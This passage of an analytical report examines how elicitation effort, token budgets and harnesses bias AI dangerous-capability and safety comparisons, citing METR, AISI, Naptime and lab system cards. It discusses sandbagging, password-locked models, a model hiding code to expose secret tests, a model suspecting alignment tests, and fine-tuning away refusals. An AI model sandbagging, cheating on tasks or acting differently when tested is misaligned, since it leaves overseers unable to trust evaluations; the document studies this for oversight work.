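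Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, objected that this estimate is biased downward. Their alternative forbids repeats, which leaves three pairs in the example and raises the estimate to 75.3. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased version varies more from one search to the next. In their simulations the original estimate was closer to the truth on average, and in a test with two real classifiers it picked the worse one less often. The disagreement matters mainly for small searches, since the two estimates were very similar with 100 recorded tries.

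Both sides want researchers to report scores together with the budget, and the 2019 experiments show why. Dodge and colleagues gave two classifiers, logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a neural network, 50 tries each at sorting sentences into five grades, from very negative to very positive. With a budget of fewer than ten tries, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy. With larger budgets the network was ahead, and after all 50 tries its best score was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression.

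Dodge and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison of four models on a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated how many random settings they would have to try for each model to match its published score. The simplest baseline needed about two tries and the paper's own new model about twenty. A large search raised every model well above its published score, and the ranking changed with the number of settings tried. The original paper did not report how the settings were chosen, so Dodge and colleagues had to pick the search ranges themselves, and their figures are only a rough guide to how much tuning each model originally received.

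Such guesswork was usually necessary. In a random sample of 50 papers from a leading 2018 conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of tries and 8% the range of settings searched. Readers of papers that omitted these search details could not have worked out how much of a lead to expect from the search alone.

### Why baselines stay untuned

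Researchers who introduce a method usually also choose and run the baselines. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argue that this is a conflict of interest and does damage even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, a researcher may pick a training schedule that suits the new method without knowing whether it suits the old one. They add that the least careful experiments take the least work and tend to produce the most impressive results.

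In one of their experiments, they tuned the same training algorithm, AdamW, using two ranges of settings, one entirely inside the other. Both ranges looked reasonable beforehand, and each search had 20 tries. On an image-recognition task, the typical error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one, and the narrow range did better on all eight tasks. A researcher who had used the narrow range for a "new" algorithm and the broad range for an "old" one would have reported a 1.6-point improvement on the image task, even though both algorithms were AdamW and had the same number of tries.

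A baseline can also look weak because the person who ran it had a different goal. Dahl and colleagues trained one network with AdamW for two lengths of time, one 20% shorter than the other, and got nearly the same error both times. Someone who wanted the lowest possible error would naturally have published the longer run. A later researcher could then have beaten it on speed by using the same algorithm for less time.

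Researchers also look harder for faults in some results than in others. When a new method scores badly, its inventor suspects a bug and looks for it, but tends to accept a baseline's bad score because it was expected. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) adds that reviewers' preference for technical novelty encourages authors to credit a new design for gains that came from tuning, and that attention from the press and investors gives authors more reasons to favour a striking claim.

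Only some results are then published. Suppose 20 teams each test a new method that is no better than the baseline, and their measured leads vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. If only the team with the largest lead publishes, its paper will report an advance of about 3.7 points on average, even though every team was honest. Citation may make the problem worse. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a set of reporting standards for machine-learning-based science, points to evidence that findings that fail to replicate attract more citations than those that hold up.

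### The error in a measured safety difference

Elicitation affects a safety test much as tuning affects a research comparison. Let *t* be a model's score with the best credible effort, and *g* its elicitation gap. The measured score is *m* = *t* − *g*. More effort shrinks *g*, probably with diminishing returns.

Write 1 for the lab's model and 2 for the comparator. The measured difference between them is

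*m*₁ − *m*₂ = (*t*₁ − *g*₁) − (*t*₂ − *g*₂) = (*t*₁ − *t*₂) + (*g*₂ − *g*₁).

The first bracket on the right is the true difference and the second is the error. The error is zero only when both models have the same gap left. Equal hours of work don't guarantee that, because one model may need a more elaborate harness than another to perform at its best.

If testers underestimate two models by 20 points each, they will measure the difference between them correctly but underestimate how dangerous both are. Labs also compare their models with fixed danger thresholds. A threshold has no elicitation gap to cancel the model's, so the whole of *g*₁ counts as error.

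The formula makes the simplifying assumption that testing can only understate a model. In practice, luck or reward hacking can push a score above the true value, as reward hacking did in METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4. Nobody can observe *g* directly either. If a second team tries harder and gets a higher score by legitimate means, the first team's gap was at least the difference between the two scores, but nobody knows how much higher a third team would score.

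### Which model a lab gains from neglecting

Suppose two models are equally capable, and each would solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks with the best credible elicitation effort. Each scores 40% after one day of elicitation and 55% after two weeks. If a lab spends two weeks on its new model and one day on the old one, it can announce a 15-point advance in technical skill. If it does the reverse, it can announce that the new model is 15 points less capable of harm.

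A lab's progress therefore looks greater when the lab puts too little effort into the comparator, and its own model looks less capable of harm when the lab puts too little effort into testing it. The second problem is harder to catch because under-testing a lab's own model for dangerous skills doesn't hurt a competitor. A rival that is treated unfairly in a capability chart has a reason to complain, as OpenAI's employees did over the chart for Grok 3. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat a safety test properly, since they often have no access to a version of the model without safeguards.

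A lab can get a misleadingly low score for dangerous capability just by stopping elicitation early, whereas the inventor of a new method has to work hard on it to get a high score.

The same kind of skill, such as writing and running code, can be a selling point on a programming benchmark and a danger on a hacking benchmark. If a lab gives its model a good harness and a large budget for the programming benchmark but only a bare prompt for the hacking one, its own documents may show the unequal effort.

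The other safety claims follow the same pattern, although the neglected work differs.

| Claim about the lab's model | What the testers compare | Neglect that helps the claim | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is less capable of harm | Scores on dangerous tasks for this model and another | Weak prompts, few tools or a small budget for the lab's model | Capability looks too low |
| It adds little to existing danger | What people achieve with and without the model | Little time or training for the people who have the model | Added danger looks too small |
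| It is harder to attack | Attack success rates for this model and another | Weak attacks on the lab's model, or attacks designed for the other one | Resistance looks too high |
| It behaves better | Rates of misbehaviour for this model and another | Few or unrealistic opportunities for the lab's model to misbehave | Behaviour looks too good |

Extra effort on the other side of the comparison has the same effect. In a test of how much danger a model adds, a lab could recruit experts for the group without the model and give them plenty of time. Their good results would make the model's contribution look small, even if it would be large for the less skilled people the lab worries about most.

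Attack and behaviour tests can also mislead because of how testers choose the test cases. Suppose they run an old model through several hundred situations and keep the 20 in which it misbehaved most. The old model will have done badly in some of those 20 by chance, so it would probably do better on a second run. A new model that behaves no better overall would also appear to be an improvement. This is the winner's curse in reverse, since the testers have selected the worst scores instead of the best. The same problem arises when testers select attack prompts that worked on an old model.

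### How far the analogy with machine-learning research holds

The case for suspecting safety comparisons on the strength of machine learning's history needs four premises:

1. A safety score depends on the tester's effort as well as on the model.
2. Testers put unequal effort into the models they compare.
3. The lab making the claim controls the effort, and gains when its own model gets less of it.
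4. Readers cannot see the inequality or correct for it.

There is good evidence that effort changes safety scores. In AISI's tests on simulated computer networks, for example, performance was still improving at the largest budget, so a tester who stops early can greatly underestimate what a model can do.

Unequal effort is harder to establish. Labs take some comparators' scores from other developers' publications, and those developers may have used different harnesses and budgets and had different goals. A developer that published a hacking score to advertise its model's skill will probably have tried harder than one checking its model for danger. But different procedures do not always widen the gap between models, and many comparisons between a lab's own models use the same test for both. Each claim has to be checked separately to establish whether effort was unequal and which model received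 more.

Labs have an incentive to make their models look safe, but it is more mixed than researchers' incentive to make their own methods look good. Labs run or commission many of their own safety tests, and a reassuring result can make a launch easier. But a lab that underestimates what its model can do may later face an accident, a lawsuit or public embarrassment, whereas few researchers suffer much for leaving a baseline untuned. Some labs may even like a model to look formidable, because danger and commercial value often come from the same abilities. Labs' incentives are therefore a reason to check their comparisons, but they give weaker grounds for predicting which way a particular lab will err.

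Safety claims are harder for readers to check than research papers. Rendle and colleagues could rerun an old recommender system because the method and the film ratings were public. A dangerous-capability test may involve secret questions, a model nobody outside the lab can run without safeguards, and a budget no academic could afford. Some labs now publish details of their harnesses and attempts, and outside evaluators can sometimes test several versions of a model, but most readers still have to accept or distrust the score without being able to check it.

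A published safety difference is therefore weak evidence about the models unless readers know roughly how much effort went into each side. The history of machine learning does not show how often safety claims are false, because that evidence came from people who reran the comparisons, and few people have rerun safety comparisons.

### Objections

A lab knows its own model better than anyone else does, including which prompts and tool formats it saw in training, and can remove its safeguards. When one lab tests both its own model and a rival's, it therefore probably elicits its own more fully in some comparisons. The rival's score then falls further below what the rival's model can do, so a claim that the lab's own model is less capable of harm understates the difference. This doesn't apply when the rival's score comes from the rival's own testers, who have the same advantage with their model.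 The bias may reverse when a lab compares its new model with its previous one, because it may have spent a year learning to use the old model and only a few weeks on the new one, with prompts and harnesses built for the old one. Expertise also helps only if the people running the safety tests have it and get the time to use it.

Unequal effort can be harmless when it works against the claimant. Dodge and colleagues point out that in research, if a method with a small search beats one with a large search, enlarging the small search will not overturn the result. Melis and colleagues gave the LSTM 1,500 rounds of automated tuning, so a new method with fewer rounds has to beat that LSTM before anyone can conclude much. The formula gives the same result for safety. If a lab's model scores lower than the comparator even though the testers left a smaller gap for it, the true difference is larger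 than the measured one.

This defence protects the direction of a result but not its size, and it depends on knowing which gap is smaller. The number of tries is not always a good guide to that, since Dahl and colleagues got different results from two equal searches. Unequal effort can also count against one claim while helping another. If a lab elicits its own model much harder than a rival's, the comparison is cautious as evidence that its model is less dangerous, but the same two scores unfairly favour its model if the lab presents them as evidence of greater skill.

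The lessons from benchmarks apply to any single safety test, because the arithmetic is the same whether or not everyone accepts the test as a measure of safety. But safety has no single agreed score. A model can resist jailbreaks well and prompt injection badly, and testers disagree about what counts as misbehaviour. Having many tests to choose from can make false differences larger. If a lab compares two equally safe models on ten independent tests, and the measured differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the most favourable of the ten will show a lead of about 3.1 points on average. A lab can avoid this bias by publishing all ten results or by naming its main test in advance.

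The objection is stronger against the formula's "true score". A model's best possible performance on a hacking task is a reasonably clear idea, even if nobody has measured it. But a model's rate of misbehaviour depends on the situations testers put it in, and provoking it harder doesn't bring the rate closer to a true value. Testers could push a model until it misbehaved in nearly every case and learn little about ordinary use. For claims about behaviour, *t* has to mean the rate in a specified set of situations, and two people who specify different sets can both be right. The analogy is therefore strongest for capability and resistance to attack, and weakest for behaviour.

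Finally, unequal effort doesn't prove that anyone intended to mislead. Lipton and Steinhardt admit to some of the bad habits they criticise, and expect to repeat them. A 15-point error is the same size whether it came from a deadline or a decision to deceive. A pattern of errors would be more informative than a single one. If mistakes were unrelated to a lab's interests, careful retests should find them in both directions, including some that put the lab's own model at a disadvantage. Errors that consistently favoured the lab making the claim would point to bias, but time pressure, uneven scrutiny and selective publication can all produce that pattern without anyone planning it. The retests would also need to cover a fair sample of claims, because people tend to recheck results they already doubt.

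## Claims that a model is less capable of harm

A score on a dangerous-capability test shows that a model can do at least that much. To claim that a model is safe because it scored badly, a lab needs an upper bound, a level of performance that the model will not exceed in real use. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, therefore defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound. The tester chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model secretly adds to a company's code each month. The tester then builds a substitute task that resembles the harmful one or includes easier parts of it, gets the best performance they can out of the model, and uses the result to estimate an upper bound on the harm.

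A lab that argues from low scores to "below the danger threshold" relies on three premises:

1. A model that could do the harm would also do well on the substitute tasks.
2. The lab's model did badly on them.
3. The testers got about as much out of the model as anyone else could.

The argument depends heavily on the premise about elicitation, because testers can always get a low score by not trying hard. A lab can allow for some missed capability by requiring scores well below the threshold, but this margin must exceed the elicitation gap.

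A claim that a lab's model is weaker than a comparator needs a different premise, that the testers underestimated the lab's model no more than they underestimated the comparator. Even then, the comparison shows that the model is safe only if the comparator is safe. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold, and it repeatedly noted that Sonnet was less capable than Opus. Sonnet could have scored lower than Opus even if both models were above the threshold.

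### How far a larger budget moves the score

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Testers used to assume that a model that had failed after a few million tokens would keep failing. AISI and Irregular, a security company, tested this on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

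AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a little over 5 points per doubling. Attempts at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Evaluators pay far more in total because they must run many tasks several times each, but a criminal with one target could easily afford the larger budget.

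AISI's later study *More compute, more capability* converted such results into 80% time horizons. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has an 80% chance of completing. For the strongest models on AISI's hacking tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a lab had set its danger threshold at eight hours, the same model would have been well below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

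The horizon moves this much because long tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. That number rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A small token budget therefore makes agents fail the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine the horizon. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

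Newer models gained more from the extra tokens. Across the past year's releases, the frontier horizon rose about 60% more steeply when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A lab could give its new model and its previous one the same small token budget, correctly report similar scores, and miss a large difference in what they can do. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

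AISI's technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), extends the work beyond hacking. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five public benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks per benchmark. Every model made ten attempts at every task and could submit new answers within an attempt. In half of the attempts, the software showed the model how its answers had scored.

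| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
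| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets are already large. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only twelve problems. HealthBench is the clearest exception, because all six models stopped improving within its small usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. If so, a small budget probably understates a model's ability more on a hacking test than on an exam about viruses.

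The HealthBench plateau also depends on how the testers count. When McFadyen and colleagues turned its scores into passes and failures and credited each attempt with its best submission, resubmitting raised the pass rate by 14 points. When they counted only the first or last submission, the rate fell, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user could get the higher rate only by recognising the best answer.

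A single long attempt sometimes beats several short ones. Dividing the budget among ten separate attempts, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose by less than 3 points, and the three newest models did worse than with a single long attempt. A lab that reports the best of ten short attempts may therefore still underestimate its model.

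### Tools, prompts and Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting bugs in small programs. In these exercises, each model received the source code and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the bug, without writing out any reasoning, running the program or trying again. No model did well, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

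Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the set-up was unrealistic because human experts find bugs by making a guess, testing it and revising it. They built a harness called Naptime, which let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and Naptime automatically checked whether the exploit worked. These are the scores on the buffer-overflow tests, in which the model must make a program write past the end of a block of memory. A score of 1 means full success on every test.

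| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The retest raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from the 0.05 that Meta reported to 1.00. Most of the gain came from the Naptime harness. One attempt with it scored 0.71, whereas twenty attempts with Meta's prompt earned only partial credit. The weakest models gained much less from the tools, which they had trouble using. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a simpler problem, as it hadn't been told that the task was to exploit a bug. Telling it so in one added sentence raised its 20-attempt score from 0.26 to 0.72.

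Poor elicitation also reversed a ranking. With 20 attempts at Meta's prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.02 and looked much less capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.19. With Naptime, Gemini scored 0.99 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.21. Both models had the same prompt and number of attempts in each comparison, but the one using Meta's prompt measured how much their guesses varied. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model could earn partial credit under that prompt by happening to write an input of about the right length, and the GPT models' answers varied more, so they hit that length more often.

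Glazunov and Brand thought that models still needed to improve substantially before they could affect security researchers' daily work, so Meta's conclusion may have been correct even though its scores couldn't support it. Critics of Meta's testing say its next version of the benchmark listed the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method.

### The labs' reports in 2025

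Large gaps also appeared when two teams tested the same commercial model. METR's RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research tasks on which a score of 1 corresponds very roughly to a human expert. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of the benchmark, compared with 0.21 for the previous model, commonly known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same part, so the difference between the two testers' scores for that model was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

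Anthropic wrote that the scores were not directly comparable because its infrastructure differed from METR's. The teams may also have combined repeated attempts in different ways, and Anthropic ran one of the tasks only four times although the results varied a lot. Elicitation may therefore not explain all of the 0.30 difference. But Anthropic used the results to argue that the new model couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and a reader who knew of METR's result had good reason to doubt that Anthropic's testers had tried hard enough.

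In Google DeepMind's case, only the scoring changed. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher figure is more relevant to AI research, where a user can often run several candidate programs and keep the one that works. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because developers could probably make an occasional success reliable without much trouble. A model with an independent 10% chance on each try would pass such a test 65% of the time.

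Critics of the labs' 2025 reports complained about missing reasoning as well as weak elicitation. OpenAI placed its o3 model below its "high" threshold for biological risk, although o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four tests and was nearing the maximum score on the other. OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help, but it didn't explain what result would have put o3 above the threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of chemistry and biology but gave no human scores for comparison. It gave more detail on hacking. Gemini solved four of the twelve hardest challenges, which was enough to trigger an early warning, but failed the rest.

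A lab can reasonably answer that a high exam score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, because helping a novice through months of laboratory work takes more than knowing the answers. But if a model passes the substitute tasks, the lab can no longer use them to rule out the harm and needs other evidence. Critics picked these examples because they looked bad, and too little was public for anyone to survey elicitation systematically, so the cases don't show how often labs seriously underestimated a model.

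### Which failures testers should fix

Testers need some rule for deciding when they have tried hard enough to elicit a model's abilities. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks them to read the failed attempts and sort the causes. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include a model refusing on ethical grounds, the harness cutting off part of the instructions, and a model submitting an unchecked answer with most of its tokens unused. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix would help on one kind of task but hurt on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

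The testers first improve the model and harness on a set of practice tasks. They then run the test tasks, where they must correct spurious failures or count them as successes, and must count real failures as failures. Any attempts they choose to rerun or exclude must not lower the total score. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to get a better result. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to explain METR's RE-Bench score of 0.51 before making that declaration about its own.

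METR presented the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It warns in its *Resources*, a collection of testing materials, that the method can still miss capabilities, and that testers will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious. Overestimating a model is cautious when a lab compares it with a fixed threshold, but in a comparison between models, testers would have to be equally generous to both.

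METR currently follows the same outline. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff use practice tasks to choose a harness, run the model six times on each test task, and check whether it had enough tokens and whether it cheated. This takes even an experienced team at least one to two weeks per model.

### Human attackers and the model's own behaviour

The effort required depends on what the lab is trying to rule out. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes that labs often pursue with the same techniques.

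"Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that a person could get from a model by prompting it, building tools for it or training it further. The lab has to show that its testers are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but they could not match everyone who would work on it after its developer published the weights. A lab that keeps the weights secure can repeat its tests whenever prompting or training methods improve.

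"Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if real use triggered behaviour that the tests did not. The main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Skilled human testers may not solve this problem, because the model could respond to a cue that never appears in testing. A lab can try to remove sandbagging by training the model on the dangerous task, which penalises holding back.

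Redwood Research gives several reasons why such training might fail. If a lab uses five of its ten dangerous tasks for training and the other five for testing, training will never penalise a model that holds back only on a task about secretly cooperating with other AI systems if that task is in the test half. Human demonstrations can also teach a model a worse method than its own. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so an agent trained to imitate people might do worse.

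Evidence about deliberate underperformance in current models is mixed. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove the capability or block the model's release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. The correct answers are reassuring, but they may not show what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test of its honesty.

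### Recovering a hidden ability

Researchers can measure how well an elicitation technique works only if they know what the model can do. For this they train password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. They then use the technique to try to recover the full performance without the password, and compare the result with the model's score when it has the password.

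*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover hidden abilities, even when they covered only a narrow range of tasks. Reinforcement learning often worked too but was somewhat less reliable. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared a wider range of techniques and recommended further training. Prompting could also recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on programming tasks. Activation steering failed on both.

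In activation steering, testers change the numbers inside a model as it runs and leave its weights alone. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, show that it failed partly because testers had applied it in the wrong way. At each layer, a model represents its current state as a long list of numbers, *h*. The team subtracted the average state of the locked model from that of the unlocked one, which gave a direction, *v*, scaled to length one. Ordinary steering pushes the state some distance along *v*. The new method sets the state's position along *v* to *t*, the average position in the unlocked model, and changes nothing else:

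*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t* *v*.

In one small model, the locked state lay at −28 along this direction and the unlocked state at +68. As the researchers moved the state from one to the other, accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance, then rose sharply at around +31. Moving the state only to zero therefore recovered 26% of the lost performance. Moving it to the unlocked position recovered 94% to 101% across eleven locked models, about as much as further training. The method recovered 94% and 99% on two locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and 44% on a third.

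Le and colleagues used the password to find the unlocked position, but someone testing a real sandbagging model would not have it. *Activation Flow* (2026) estimates the position without the password, using a few questions with known answers. With 40 such questions, average accuracy on grade-school science rose from 5% to 85% across six locked models. Further training reached 88%, and the unlocked models scored 92%.

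These results make further training the safest general choice, but they may overstate how well it works. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Le and colleagues also failed to restore coherent output in models whose developers had used circuit-breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal states when it starts on a forbidden topic. The experiments also cover only suppressed abilities. GPT-4 Turbo did badly on Meta's tests because it had no debugger and no second try, and training to recover hidden abilities would not have supplied either.

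### Scores that are too high

More effort at elicitation also gives a model more chances to pass a test in unintended ways. In Naptime's second set of tests, which required crashing a program, GPT-4 Turbo at first scored 0.76, compared with 0.16 in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs contained an unintended, easy way to crash them. Without it, the score fell to 0.55.

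If a lab removed reward hacking from its own model's results but not from a rival's, and the correction was as large as METR's for GPT-5.4, the lab's model would appear to have a time horizon of 6 hours and an identical rival model one of 13 hours. The lab could then announce that its model was much less capable of harm.

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make the measurement unreliable. On METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one case, it included hidden code in an early submission, and that code revealed the task's secret tests. METR (2026) reported three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon.

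| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure, 11.3 hours. That may be too low, because a model that cheats on a long task might have completed it honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its task suite also gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so the suite can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

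METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest level in the company's risk framework. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on a comparison with other models, and OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's text, though METR reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions.

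### Capability claims in 2026

Outside testers now get more help with elicitation than the 2025 reports suggested. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards, access to the model's raw reasoning, and instructions for setting up Codex, its coding harness. OpenAI asks all capability testers to run at least a baseline in Codex so that they don't measure a weaker setup than customers use. Anthropic gave AISI early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI tested one with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Outside coverage remains uneven. By May 2026, METR had published a time horizon for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

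Some of the main capability claims are now that a model is more capable of harm, not less. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. In its later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes them as its strongest released models for hacking and reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in the card. Weak elicitation of Mythos 5.1 can't explain its lead, though weak elicitation of Opus 5 could have exaggerated it.

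Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, is the clearest case of a lab claiming that a model is less capable of harm. ITPro reported that Anthropic described the model's hacking abilities as less advanced than those of Mythos Preview and said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. That statement describes an attempt but not its result. To find out whether the attempt worked, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without those efforts.

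The public comparisons were with other models. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summarises the system card as showing that Opus 4.7 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, while its overall capabilities were ahead of Opus 4.6 and well behind Mythos Preview. If the training had worked, one would expect the model to improve in general but not at hacking. This could also happen if the model got less elicitation on the hacking tests than on the others, or if the general improvements were in skills that hacking doesn't use much.

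Mowshowitz also accepts the broader argument that if Mythos Preview did not cross the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy, then Opus 4.7, being weaker, presumably didn't either. This is reasonable when one model is much weaker than the other on many tests, since a moderate difference in elicitation would not reverse the ranking. But any mistake in the assessment of Mythos Preview carries over to the assessment of Opus 4.7.

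The next model, Opus 4.8, was slightly better at hacking than Opus 4.7. CyberScoop reports that it averaged about 5 out of 16 on a test of writing exploits, compared with nearly 10 for Mythos Preview. The comparison also matters for the later Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic set up to pass some hacking and biology questions to Opus 4.8. CyberScoop points out that even if Opus 4.8 answered all of them, users would still get impressive help with hacking, though not help available only from Anthropic.

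None of these comparisons shows whether Opus 4.7 lost the hacking skills that Anthropic tried to reduce or only became less likely to use them. This is worth checking because, in the password-lock experiments, a few good demonstrations often restored abilities that training had suppressed. Anthropic could briefly train Opus 4.7 on hacking tasks and measure how quickly it improved. If its score rose sharply after a few examples, the skills were probably still there, and anyone who stole the weights could recover them with as little training.

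## Claims that a model adds little to existing danger

A lab that cannot show that its model is harmless may still argue that the model's marginal risk is small, meaning that it adds little danger compared with a chosen baseline. Companies have not agreed on a baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), baselines in use include earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model, and competitors' models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead uses a world without language model use as its baseline, and estimates the risk there from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement.

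How much danger a model appears to add can depend on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory project with a search engine, 12% with the best model already free to download, and 15% with a lab's new model. The new model adds 10 percentage points compared with the search engine, but only 3 compared with the free model.

The measured difference also depends on how hard the lab's testers worked to get the best performance from each model. If they gave the free model a good harness and measured 12%, but gave the new model only a bare prompt and measured 13%, the apparent addition would shrink from 3 points to 1.

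### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. A company cannot recall such a model or stop people from training away its refusals. Before the release, OpenAI researchers used the company's own training methods to test how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had good engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

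The team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They also trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve hacking exercises at a command line.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past their refusals, but gave them none of the extra training that gpt-oss received. To represent a rival that could browse the web, it added Perplexity Deep Research, which apparently runs on a DeepSeek model. It also compared gpt-oss with its own o3, which it had placed below its "High" danger threshold.

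| Version of gpt-oss | Compared with | Treatment of the comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further trained | o3 | Refusals removed | One point ahead on one of four in-house tests, behind on the other three |
| Further trained | Open-weight rivals | No further training | Clearly ahead on one in-house test, level or slightly ahead on the others |
| As released, without a browser | Open-weight rivals | As released | On most tests, at least one rival scored about as well |

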